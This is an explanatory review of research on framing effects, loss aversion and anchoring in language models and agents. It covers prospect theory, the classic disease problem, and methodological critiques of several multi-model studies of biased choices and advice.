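# Framing, anchoring and loss aversion in the choices of language models and agents

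## What framing, loss aversion and anchoring are, and how a model is tested for them

Framing effects, loss aversion and anchoring are patterns in human judgement and choice that psychologists have studied since the 1970s. A framing effect is a change in choice that follows a change in wording alone. Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Both depend on a reference point, the level against which a person counts an outcome as a gain or a loss. Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate or offer to move towards a number the person saw beforehand. Researchers now run the psychologists' tests on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. They also test agents, which are language models that take a series of actions, such as searching, buying or trading, for someone else.

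### The disease problem

Much of this work goes back to a question that Tversky and Kahneman (1981) put to students in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. The students had to imagine an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people, and choose between two programmes against it. Programme A would save 200 people for certain. Programme B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the 152 students, 72% chose Programme A.

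Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes stated as deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die. Under programme D there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. This time 22% took the certain option and 78% gambled.

A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. Theories of rational choice assume description invariance, meaning that equivalent descriptions of the same options lead to the same choice. The students' answers violate this assumption. The usual measure is the framing gap, which is the percentage choosing the safe option under gain wording minus the percentage choosing it under loss wording. Here the gap is 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points.

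The two wordings may not be equivalent, because "200 people will be saved" doesn't say what happens to the other 400, and a reader might take it to mean at least 200. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, concede that their own two versions of the outbreak may not read as exact complements. If they don't, some of the difference in choices is a reasonable response to two slightly different questions.

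### Prospect theory, with numbers

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation comes from prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky (1979) had proposed in *Prospect Theory* to describe how people choose under risk. In prospect theory, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, rather than the final states of wealth used in the older expected utility theory. Sensitivity falls with distance from that point, so the step from a $10 gain to a $20 gain feels bigger than the step from $110 to $120, and the same is true of losses. Losses also weigh more than gains of the same size. People give small probabilities too much weight, and moderate and large ones too little.

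Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave these ideas a form that one can calculate with. The value of a gain or loss x is

v(x) = x^α for x ≥ 0

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for x < 0

The exponents α and β bend the curve when they are below 1, and λ is the coefficient of loss aversion: λ = 1 means equal weight, and above 1 losses count more. A weighting function then replaces each probability p. For a gain it is

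w⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and for a loss, w⁻(p) has the same shape with δ in place of γ. In a gamble with one gain and one loss, each value gets multiplied by its weight and the two products are added.

To estimate the parameters, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure amounts in three one-hour sessions. The median estimates were α = β = 0.88, λ = 2.25, γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69. Later researchers dispute how large λ is in people, but 2.25 remains the best-known figure. (Because α and β came out equal, λ is the same for large and small stakes. With unequal exponents the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain would change with the amount.)

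Take a coin toss that pays $150 on heads and costs $100 on tails. On average it earns $25.

- The gain has the value 150^0.88 ≈ 82.2.
- The loss has the value −2.25 × 100^0.88 ≈ −2.25 × 57.5 ≈ −129.5.
- The weights for a one-half chance are w⁺(0.5) ≈ 0.421 and w⁻(0.5) ≈ 0.454.
- The total is 0.421 × 82.2 − 0.454 × 129.5 ≈ 34.6 − 58.8 ≈ −24.

Not playing has a value of zero, so someone with these parameters turns the bet down. If only λ changes, to 1, the total is about +8.5 and the person plays. A gamble that can end in either a gain or a loss is called a mixed gamble.

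The formula only roughly describes even the students whose choices it was fitted to. With the median parameters, it predicts that a person would accept a coin toss that could lose them $100 only if the prize were at least about $274. When asked directly, the students wanted a median of $202. That answer gives λ ≈ 2.0 if value is proportional to money and both outcomes count equally, but about 1.7 with the curve and weights above. Values of λ from different experiments are therefore comparable only if the researchers made the same assumptions about the rest of the formula.

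### Risk aversion, reflection, framing and loss aversion

These four are easy to run together, because a preference for the safe option can come from any of them.

Risk aversion, as Kahneman and Tversky define it, is a preference for a sure amount over any gamble with that amount as its average. This definition doesn't depend on losses or a reference point. The reflection effect is a change in attitude to risk when gains become losses. Offered 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000, 80% of respondents took the sure sum. When the choice was between a sure loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, 92% gambled. This change doesn't violate description invariance, because winning 3,000 and losing 3,000 are different outcomes.

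A framing effect occurs when a choice changes even though the final outcomes stay the same. Kahneman and Tversky tested this with a money problem similar to the disease problem. They told one group that it had received 1,000 and could take either 500 more or an even chance of 1,000 more, and 84% took the 500. They told another group that it had received 2,000 and had to either give up 500 or take an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69% gambled. Both groups were choosing between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, so only the reference point differed. Framing can also lead people to make a dominated pair of choices, meaning that another available pair is better.

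A large framing gap is not a sign of strong loss aversion, because the disease problem can produce a reversal without any. Suppose λ = 1, probabilities count at face value, and only the curvature of the value function remains. Counted in lives saved, the sure option is worth 200^0.88 ≈ 105.9 and the gamble is worth a third of 600^0.88, or about 92.8, so the sure option is preferred. Counted in deaths, the sure option is worth −400^0.88 ≈ −194.9 and the gamble is worth two thirds of −600^0.88, or about −185.6, so the preference reverses. Restoring λ multiplies both death figures by the same number and doesn't change their order.

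Probability weights can also contribute to the gap. With the 1992 estimates, w⁻(2/3) is about 0.56, which makes the gamble in the loss frame even more attractive, while w⁺(1/3) is about 0.34 and hardly matters. A larger λ can widen the gap somewhat if choices are noisy and become more reliable as the difference in value grows, but one still cannot infer λ from the gap.

Measuring λ requires mixed gambles, which offer both a possible gain and a possible loss, because the coefficient applies only to losses. Refusing such a gamble could still be ordinary risk aversion, so Tversky and Kahneman tested for that in 1992. They took an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50, increased the loss to $50, and asked how large the prize had to be to compensate. The median answer was $112, so $30 of extra loss required $62 of extra gain, a ratio of about 2.1. They then added $70 to every amount, so that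 the worst result was a gain of $20. Now a $30 reduction in the smaller prize required only $29 more on the larger one. A general dislike of spread-out results would not explain why the asymmetry disappeared when there were no losses.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is a different kind of bias, in which a number seen earlier shifts a later estimate. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a typical test, which asks a model whether the prevalence of a disease is more or less than 80% and then asks for an estimate. The model shows anchoring if its estimate is higher after seeing 80% than after seeing a low number. The task involves no gains or losses and no safe or risky options. It often has a correct answer, so researchers can tell whether the anchor made the estimate worse. In the disease problem used to test framing, either programme is a defensible choice, and the only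 fault is choosing inconsistently between the two wordings.

Prospect theory's formulas would not produce this shift. In bargaining, though, anchoring and reference-point effects can occur together. A high opening price may raise the buyer's estimate of what the goods are worth, and it may also become a reference point that makes any lower price look like a gain. A test that records only the final price can't separate the two effects.

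### Putting the question to a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If z is the model's raw score for a token and T is the temperature, the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). At T = 1, the draws follow the model's own probabilities. As T approaches zero, the top-scoring token is chosen almost every time.

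At temperature zero a model tends to repeat itself, so the share of safe choices on a single problem comes out at 0% or 100%. Researchers who use that setting, as Huang and colleagues do, need many different problems, and they pair each item that contains a trigger with a control that lacks it. Researchers can instead ask the same question repeatedly at a higher temperature. Chandramouli and Gernand used a temperature of 1.0 and ran each combination of scenario, wording and available information 30 times, always in a new conversation. With 30 runs, a share near one half has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. They therefore combine four topics when comparing wordings, which gives 120 runs per wording and reduces the margin to about 9 points.

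Thirty runs of a model, however, measure how often one system gives an answer, whereas the 72% in the disease problem is the share of students who gave it. Running the model more times also doesn't show how much the result depends on the exact wording. When Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased their scenarios without changing the numbers or the gain or loss wording, the framing gap moved by between 7 and 50 points, depending on the model, so a very precise estimate for one phrasing can be a poor estimate for another.

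With open models, researchers can read the probabilities of the answer tokens directly instead of sampling answers. *CoBRA* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2025), a toolkit for giving simulated people a chosen level of bias, does this where possible and uses repeated queries for closed models. Its pilot experiment tested models on what the paper calls the Asian Disease study, with ten queries for each of 15 scenarios at temperature 0.25. In the printed example prompt, one programme saves 200 people and the other results in 400 deaths, both for certain, and the model rates its preference on a five-point scale. That example has no gamble, so despite the study's name it measures a preference for positive wording, and the result can't be compared with the students' 72% and 22%.

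The order of the options can also distort the results. On multiple-choice opinion questions, Huang and colleagues found that three models picked the first option 77 to 79% of the time, against a chance rate of 36.8%. If the safe programme always came first, this habit would raise the share of safe choices under both wordings and shrink the gap between them towards zero. If the order differed between the wordings, it could create a gap even when the wording had no effect. Kahneman and Tversky already swapped the left and right positions on their questionnaires, and Chandramouli and Gernand randomise the position on every run.

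The disease problem has been in print since 1981, usually with the percentages of people who chose each answer, and may well be in a model's training data. This could exaggerate a framing effect, if the model reproduces the majority answer to each version, or hide one, if the model answers consistently because textbooks explain the trick. Researchers change the story to reduce this risk. Chandramouli and Gernand add scenarios about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, and word every topic both ways so that the effect of wording can be separated from the effect of topic. But their fund holds $600,000, of which $200,000 is safe, and the other scenarios keep the same proportions, so a model trained on the original problem could still recognise it.

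Once the models were given extra details about the options, almost all of the gap that remained in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o (two OpenAI models) came from the outbreak described in deaths, the scenario most like the textbook one. Memorization of the textbook scenario could explain this, and so could the explicit mention of people dying, but the study tested neither explanation.

Most of the classic choices given to people were hypothetical, but the lack of real stakes matters less for the human results than it might seem. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman reported little difference between people who received a flat fee and people whose pay depended on their choices. A questionnaire can't show whether a model that picks a gamble in its answers would also place the bet when it controls an account.

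### What "human-like" could mean

Papers in this field often report that a model shows a human-like bias. The weakest version of this claim is that the model's bias has the same direction as people's, meaning that it chooses the safe option more often under gain wording than under loss wording. All six models in Chandramouli and Gernand's study show this pattern when given only the scenario.

A claim about the size of an effect requires more evidence, including a human figure for comparison. The 50-point difference from 1981 is one candidate. Chandramouli and Gernand also surveyed 198 students and found a 19-point difference in decisions where the students had read little or no extra information. But each topic appeared in only one wording, and the gain-worded topics always came first, so the effect of wording can't be separated from the effects of topic and order. They therefore decline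 to compare the sizes directly. To show that a model's effect is as large as people's, a study has to compare it with a particular group of people who answered the same questions in the same order.

In the most demanding version of the test, a model must show the same pattern of choices as people across tasks. In the 1992 experiment, people avoided risk when a gain was likely and sought it when a loss was likely. When the probabilities were small, they did the reverse, seeking risk for gains and avoiding it for losses. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four parts of this pattern. A model that chose the safe option whenever it read "saved" and the gamble whenever it read "die" could reproduce the human results on the disease problem to the percentage point and still fail this test.

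Even if a model's choices fully matched the human pattern, this would show only a similarity in behaviour. Liu and colleagues define bias by observable responses alone, and caution that a model can reproduce the human pattern without having the corresponding human bias internally.

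## Gain and loss wording in a single question

GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, was among the first language models given these tests. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) treated it as a participant in an experiment and gave it the pairs of money problems behind prospect theory. For each problem, they recorded the probability that the model would pick the gamble.

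GPT-3 showed three of the six effects tested. It showed a framing effect and a certainty effect, which is a preference for a guaranteed outcome even when a gamble has a slightly higher average payoff. It also gave more weight to the difference between two small probabilities, such as 1% and 2%, than to an equal difference between two large ones. It did not show the reflection effect, the isolation effect (a change in preference when a gamble is split into stages) or a greater sensitivity to differences between small amounts than between large ones.

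GPT-3 showed a small framing effect on a problem where both wordings offer a choice between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with 1,000 or 2,000. It chose the sure amount with probability 0.48 under gain wording and 0.38 under loss wording (Binz and Schulz, 2022, preprint appendix). The gap was 10 percentage points, compared with 53 among Kahneman and Tversky's respondents.

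The same list suggests why the reflection effect was missing. When GPT-3 chose between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, it gambled 28% of the time if the amounts were gains and 69% if they were losses, much as people do. But it did the same with tiny probabilities, where people usually do the reverse. When the choice was between a sure 5 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000, it gambled 10% of the time for gains and 83% for losses. It gambled more on losses in four of the five gain-loss pairs, so it seems to have reacted to the word "losing" largely regardless of the odds.

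GPT-3 did not show the isolation effect, but its choices were still inconsistent. One problem describes a game with a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where the prize is either 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000. The player has to choose before the game starts, so the choice is effectively between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. GPT-3 chose the riskier option 67% of the time in the staged version and 22% of the time when it saw the final chances directly. People switch in the opposite direction, so this doesn't count as the isolation effect. It still violates description invariance, and the difference is much larger than the framing gap.

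Binz and Schulz also gave GPT-3 twelve classic vignettes, short stories with a question at the end. Every answer was either correct or a mistake that people commonly make, but Binz and Schulz didn't trust the result because GPT-3 had probably seen these or similar stories in training. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models* (Stella, Hills and Kenett, 2023), a published reply, discusses the same concern. Small changes also made GPT-3's answers less like people's. It solved a well-known card puzzle when the cards were in their usual order, but not when Binz and Schulz reordered them.

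Binz and Schulz argue that the prompts for tasks like the money problems, which produced the framing result, can't have been in the training data because a program generated them. This argument holds for the 13,000 gambles they took from a benchmark, but it is weaker for the framing pair, which uses amounts that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. However, a model that reproduced the majority answers from 1979 would have shown a much larger framing gap, as well as the reflection and isolation effects.

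### Six models, four scenarios

Binz and Schulz varied the currency, the option labels and the instruction to see whether GPT-3 still chose well, but they didn't check whether the framing gap persisted. That kind of check was central to Chandramouli and Gernand's study, which collected 11,519 choices from six models in November 2026. All six answered directly, without reasoning first. Chandramouli and Gernand turned off reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they left out reasoning models because earlier work had found them largely insensitive to framing. The three OpenAI models are versions dated between July 2024 and April 2025.

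In every scenario, the safe option keeps a third of what is at risk, and the gamble keeps either all of it or none. The gamble's chance of success is one in three for the outbreak and the storm, but is given only as "between 10% and 50%" for the reserve fund and the wildfire. Originally, the outbreak and the fund were worded only as gains and the storm and the wildfire only as losses, and mirrored versions reverse this.

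The table shows the results, including runs in which the models could read extra information before choosing. The gaps are in percentage points and were calculated before rounding.

| Model | Safe choices with no cards, gain / loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
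| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

With no cards, all six models had a large gap, from 27 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. The models differed mostly under loss wording, where they chose the safe option between 5% and 70% of the time. Under gain wording, they all chose it at least 83% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still preferred the safe option under loss wording, so the wording weakened their preference without reversing it.

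### What the information cards changed

The model first saw the scenario and the names of seven cards, which covered cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who is affected. Each card had one line about each option. The model picked up to two, three or four cards, depending on the limit, then read them and answered. The models nearly always opened as many cards as they were allowed.

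GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4 with four cards. GPT-4o-mini's gap fell from 60 to 36 with two cards, then rose to 66 with four. Qwen3's gap almost vanished with two cards, then partly returned. Chandramouli and Gernand had set a threshold of 10 points in advance for most of the runs, and they required the whole 95% confidence interval to lie inside it. Only two of the 18 combinations of model and card limit passed: GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two.

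The content of the cards is one reason to doubt that information removes the framing effect in some models. Most of the cards favour the safe option, because the gamble takes effect later, has more side effects or does more harm if it fails. Only the benefits card offers anything in the gamble's favour. Under gain wording the models already chose the safe option almost every time, so a push towards safety could only show up under loss wording. That push would close the gap between the two wordings even if the models were as sensitive to wording as before.

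Gemini 2.5 Flash may be an example. In a regression that accounts for topic and version, loss wording divided the odds of a safe choice by about eight, both with no cards and with four cards. Dividing the odds by eight lowers a safe share of 97% to 80%, but a share of 99.5% only to 96%. The same effect therefore produces a much smaller gap when nearly everything else already favours the safe option.

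The cards also mix the two wordings. Whichever wording the scenario uses, the benefits card describes what each option would save and the worst-case card describes what it would lose, so a model that opens both sees the outcomes as gains and as losses. For every model, at least 90% of the runs with a limit of three or four included the worst-case card. The smaller gap could come from the new facts, the restated outcomes, or the mixture of wordings, and the experiment can't separate these.

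Going from no cards to two also changes the format. Without cards a model answers at once, but with cards it makes a selection first and answers in a second step. Chandramouli and Gernand didn't run the two-step version with empty or irrelevant cards, so the format may explain some of the drop. From two cards to four, where the format stays the same, the gap shrank by 7 to 13 points in four models but grew by 8 in Qwen3 and 30 in GPT-4o-mini.

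GPT-4o-mini's results don't fit the idea that the cards simply push models towards safety. When the number of cards rose from two to four, its safe choices under loss wording fell from 60% to 34%, even though it read more arguments for the safe option. It also opened the benefits card more often, in 86% of runs instead of 41%. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 went from 12% to 82% on the same card while its gap shrank.

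### The outbreak and the paraphrases

In the outbreak scenario with cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option, "400 people will die for certain", in only 66 of 90 runs, and GPT-4o chose it in 59 of 90. Both models chose the safe option at least 96.7% of the time in every other scenario. Without the outbreak scenario, their gaps with cards would have been between 0 and 3 points.

With a limit of two cards, the gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o was already 2 points or less on the four original scenarios, but it was 22 and 29 points, respectively, on the mirrored versions. Without the mirrored versions, two cards would have seemed enough to remove the framing effect. In Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o-mini, the effect also appeared outside the outbreak scenario. GPT-4o-mini's lowest share of safe choices with cards, 19 of 90, was for the reserve fund described as a loss, a scenario in which nobody dies.

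Light paraphrasing also moved the no-card gap, by 7 to 50 points. Each original scenario had two paraphrases, with edits such as changing "200 people are saved for certain" to "200 people will definitely be saved". A 50-point shift is as large as the entire gap among the 1981 students. Each version had only 60 runs per wording, so a shift of a few points would be noise, but a shift of 50 would not.

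Reading cards made most of the models steadier. The gap then varied by 12 points or less in four of them and by up to 20 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. In GPT-4o-mini it still varied by 35 to 48 points at every limit. A single figure for that model's framing gap is nearly meaningless unless it is reported with the sentence that produced it. Steering the model by wording would also be difficult, since a phrase that worked in one test might have little effect after a light edit.

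*FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark covering law, medicine, finance and instructions to simulated robots, found similar instability in questions that have a correct answer. Open models with moderate average accuracy had almost no consistency, because a model that answered a question correctly could get it wrong when the same framing was phrased differently.

### The student comparison

The 198 students in Chandramouli and Gernand's survey read the four original scenarios and chose how many cards to open. When they decided after opening no cards or one, they picked the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. The difference was 19 points, with a confidence interval from 8 to 30. When they decided after opening two or more cards, there was no clear difference.

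All six models had larger gaps than the students' 19 points when they read no cards, but this doesn't show that the models are more easily swayed than people. The wording was mixed with topic and order, and the students also opened fewer cards in the loss scenarios, possibly because they were tired. They opened none or one in 28% of the gain decisions and 54% of the loss decisions. Their decisions were grouped by how many cards they chose to open, so the 19-point gap also depends on that choice.

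Across all 792 decisions, regardless of the number of cards, the figures are 67% and 56%, a difference of 11 points. This comparison avoids the sorting but still has the problems of topic and order. The models started a new conversation for every scenario and had to name their cards before reading any, whereas a student could read one card and then decide whether to open another.

### Does "200 are saved" mean "at least 200"?

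David Mandel, who studies how people interpret such statements, argued that the "at least" reading could explain the human answers to the disease problem. If readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, the safe programme might save more than 200. If they take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, it might save fewer than 200. It would then be sensible to choose the safe programme in the first case and the gamble in the second. *Exactly* (Joe and Leif, 2013), a post on the research blog Data Colada, explains this argument and repeats Mandel's experiment.

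The gamble can't be given an "at least" reading, because the problem states what happens if it succeeds and if it fails. According to *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, adding the missing half of the safe option ("and 400 people not saved") or cutting the matching half of the gamble radically changes the effect. The original problem, as quoted in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, tells readers to treat its figures as "exact scientific estimates", which discourages the "at least" reading of the safe option but doesn't rule it out.

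Mandel tested his idea by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% of his participants chose the safe programme when it was described in lives saved and 26% when it was described in deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, which halved the gap from 32 points to 16. But he had only about 38 people in each group, and the reduction was not statistically significant. Joe and Leif used about 98 per group and still found a strong framing effect with "exactly". Their colleague, who always includes the word in his class exercise, had found figures of 63% and 25% over two years. Mandel published a response to Joe and Leif's replication.

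More recent evidence from people also suggests that the objection is not a full explanation. In a sample of US adults, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* found a framing effect even when both options were fully described, and the wording of the descriptions accounted for only part of the effect. Incomplete descriptions may therefore exaggerate the human effect, but it doesn't depend on them.

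*Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) was an early test of this effect in a language model. It gave GPT-3 704 versions of the disease problem, with either a gain wording ("Exactly 200 people will be saved") or a loss wording ("Exactly 400 people will die"). The prompts also varied the population size, the probabilities, and the order and labels of the options. When the chance of saving everyone was below one half, GPT-3 chose the gamble 11.3% of the time under the gain wording and 60.0% under the loss wording. The word "exactly" rules out reading the numbers as "at least", so that reading can't explain the gap of about 49 points.

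The gap narrowed to 9 points, though, when the chance of saving everyone was above one half. In that range, GPT-3 gambled 84% of the time under gain wording and 94% under loss wording. Both options always saved the same number of people on average, so a higher chance of success was no reason to switch to the gamble. *Capturing Failures* suggests that people might behave similarly in that range, but it didn't test any human participants.

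Chandramouli and Gernand used "exactly" in one paraphrase of the outbreak and one of the storm, but reported only how much the gap varied across versions. Their cards are more informative here, because the benefits card and the worst-case card together rule out the "at least" reading, whichever wording the scenario uses. If at least 200 of 600 people are saved and at least 400 are not, then exactly 200 are saved. At the four-card limit, GPT-4o-mini opened the worst-case card in 95% of runs and the benefits card in 86%, so it opened both in at least 81%. Its gap over all versions at that limit was 58 points, and a misreading of "200" is unlikely to explain much of that.

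## Gain and loss wording inside longer scenarios and in advice

The disease problem is only a few lines long, but people who consult a model usually tell it a longer story about a company, a dispute or an illness. That story may affect the answer as much as the wording of the outcomes does. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested this by putting the same odds into different stories.

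### The same odds in seven stories

Each story offers three options. The safe one gives half a point for certain, the middle one has an even chance of one point or nothing, and the riskiest has a one-in-four chance of two points. All three are worth half a point on average. The points stand for market share, career advancement, a lead in a championship game, or control of territory or trade routes. Each story has a gain version, which describes an opportunity, and a loss version, which describes a threat.

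Payne gave each of five models every version 25 times. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 answered without extended reasoning. The other two, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking switched on, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table pools all five models, and the framing gaps were calculated before rounding.

| Story | Safe choices, gain version | Safe choices, loss version | Framing gap |
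|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% | 81 |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% | 42 |
| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% | 30 |
| Border dispute, in French | 40% | 25% | 15 |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% | −3 |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% | −6 |
| Career change | 42% | 87% | −46 |

The largest framing gap in the table comes from a sports story, and the career story has a larger gap than either English military story, in the opposite direction. These results don't support Payne's claim in the abstract that military stories produce far larger framing effects than civilian ones. All five models, including the two reasoning models, took more risk under the loss version of the championship story and less under the loss version of the career story.

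The level of risk chosen also varied between stories. In the championship story, 86% of replies to the loss version chose the riskiest option. In the three English stories about conflict between states, only one reply did, and the shift was towards the middle option. In the French translation of the border dispute, 12 replies chose the riskiest option, compared with none in English.

The main difficulty with these results is that the two versions of a story describe different situations. In the gain version of the championship story, the game is tied with two minutes left. Half a point is enough to win, so a coach who only wants the title should take the certain half point. In the loss version, the team trails by 15 points and none of the options would close the gap, so playing safe still means losing. GPT-4o gave much the same reason for its gamble, and a sensible person might also switch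 from the safe option to the gamble without violating description invariance.

The other stories have the same problem. In the loss version of the career story, the person's industry is laying people off, which makes a guaranteed job worth more. In the loss version of the border dispute, a rival has occupied the country's own territory, while in the gain version the crisis is a chance to expand. In one reply, o3 defended sending forces as legal self-defence, a reason that fits only the loss version. The study therefore shows that a model's willingness to take risks depends heavily on the situation, but it doesn't show how much of the change comes from gain and loss wording.

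### The version without a story

Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the same odds in mathematical notation. The starting position was below zero in the loss version and zero in the gain version. When the models were free to call the options equal, o3 did so in all 200 runs and GPT-4o in 196. When they had to pick one, both chose the certain option in every valid answer. The framing gap disappeared, and Payne concludes that the bias is embedded in the language of the stories.

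But the mathematical prompt itself determines the result. It defines the value of a change Δ as

V(Δ) = Δ

and asks for the option with the highest average value. In the terms of prospect theory, this sets α, β and λ all to 1, which removes both the curvature and the loss aversion. The prompt also measures every change from the starting position. If that position is −3 and the safe option ends at −2.5, then Δ = −2.5 − (−3) = 0.5, exactly as in the gain version. No outcome ever counts as a loss. A strongly loss-averse person who did the exercise correctly would also find a three-way tie.

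So the models followed a formula correctly, which is weak evidence of how they would choose without one. The forced choices are weak evidence too. In one reply, o3 called the risk-free option a natural tie-breaker, but that option was also listed first, and models often favour the first option. A better control would state the odds in plain words, without a story or value function, and would include all five models.

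### Do models learn the bias from language?

Payne claims more broadly that models acquire this human bias by learning human language. His stories and options were new, so the models probably weren't reciting a remembered answer. Nor were they simply gambling whenever a prompt mentioned losses, because the results differed between stories. But all five models learned from human text, and the experiment can't show whether that training caused the bias without a comparison that varies it. The prompts also cast the model as a coach, a chief executive or a head of state, so it may have been imitating how such a person would decide.

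In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compared how two stages of training affect a model's biases: pretraining on a large body of text, and later finetuning on examples of instructions and answers. They finetuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, then measured 32 biases, including framing and loss aversion. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same finetuning data, and versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

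This supports Payne's claim more directly than his own experiment does. However, the comparison covers all 32 biases together, so framing could be an exception, and OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in training text. Finetuning also matters, since *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) had found stronger biases in models trained to follow instructions. In the later experiment, OLMo was an exception on the certainty effect, scoring 0.00 before finetuning and −0.13 after, on a scale from −1 to 1.

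### Rewording a story while keeping its facts

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) reframed moral dilemmas, medical triage cases, court cases and conflicts between personal obligations without changing the facts. This flipped 28.6% of decisions on average. But ordinary paraphrases also flipped about 18% of decisions in the three small open models the study focused on, so most of the 28.6% isn't specific to framing.

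Retelling a scenario to emphasise different values had the clearest effect, flipping 36 to 47% of decisions, depending on the model, compared with 18 to 22% for paraphrases. More vivid descriptions of the options had no more effect than a paraphrase. The retellings may not keep the facts quite constant, because one example turns "a post with harmful ideology" into "a contested idea raising an open debate", which changes the judgement of the post as well as the wording.

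### A vote between isolated models

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses a scenario in which the choice also affects other people. Everyone votes for A or B. Those who choose A always survive, and those who choose B die unless most people choose B.

One wording addresses the individual: you will survive if you choose A, and you will die if you choose B and fewer than half of voters do. The other describes the group: the B voters die if most choose A, and everyone survives if most choose B. The table shows how many replies were for B, the option that risks the voter's life, with differences in percentage points.

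| Model family | Chose B, individual wording | Chose B, group wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 90 |
| Llama | 5 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 89 |
| Qwen | 5 of 90 | 70 of 90 | 72 |
| Gemini | 0 of 55 | 37 of 55 | 67 |
| GPT | 2 of 99 | 67 of 100 | 65 |
| DeepSeek | 3 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 50 |
| GLM | 7 of 45 | 28 of 45 | 47 |
| Grok | 14 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 18 |

Every family moved towards B under the group wording, although Grok's change was not statistically significant. Each model answered each version only five times, at a low temperature, so 40 replies provide much less information than one reply from each of 40 models would. The model counts are also inconsistent, because the appendix lists six Claude models, which would give 30 replies per wording, not 40.

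Both wordings mention survival and death but differ in whose survival they emphasise, so this isn't a gain-loss framing effect in the usual sense. The puzzle also circulates online, so the models may have been trained on arguments about the answer. *Red button or blue button dilemma*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, describes the puzzle in words close to the group wording.

An "agent" in this study is a single reply from a model with no memory and no contact with other models, so the experiment can't show whether a framing effect lasts over many steps. Wang and Zhang argue that isolation amplifies the effect, but they had no comparison group of models that could communicate.

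### Advice about a stated chance

People who ask a model for advice often mention a probability, such as the success rate of a treatment. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether the advice depends on whether the user states the chance of success or the chance of failure. In one scenario, a user is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version states a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version states a 40% chance that it will not. Unlike Payne's stories, the two versions describe the same situation.

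The benchmark has 240 scenarios about health, finance, careers and education, and legal or consumer rights, each with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success. Seven models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rate the risk from 1 to 5.

The recommendation differed between gain and loss wording in 2,153 of 6,644 matched sets, or 32.4%. Only 42 sets, or 0.63%, went from "yes" to "no" or from "no" to "yes". The most common change, in 1,301 sets, was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. Another 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". Together these make up 92% of the changes, so when the advice changed, loss wording nearly always made it more cautious.

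GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation in 63% of sets, while the other six models did so in 22% (Qwen3-VL-235B) to 33% (GPT-5). Random variation can't explain most of this. In a follow-up with three models and more conversational prompts, answers disagreed 7% of the time when the same wording was repeated and 34% of the time when the wordings were opposite.

Some of the change may still be reasonable. A user who mentions the chance of failure may be signalling doubt, and a human adviser might respond to that. The scenarios also don't say how bad failure would be, so most of them have no correct answer to judge the advice against.

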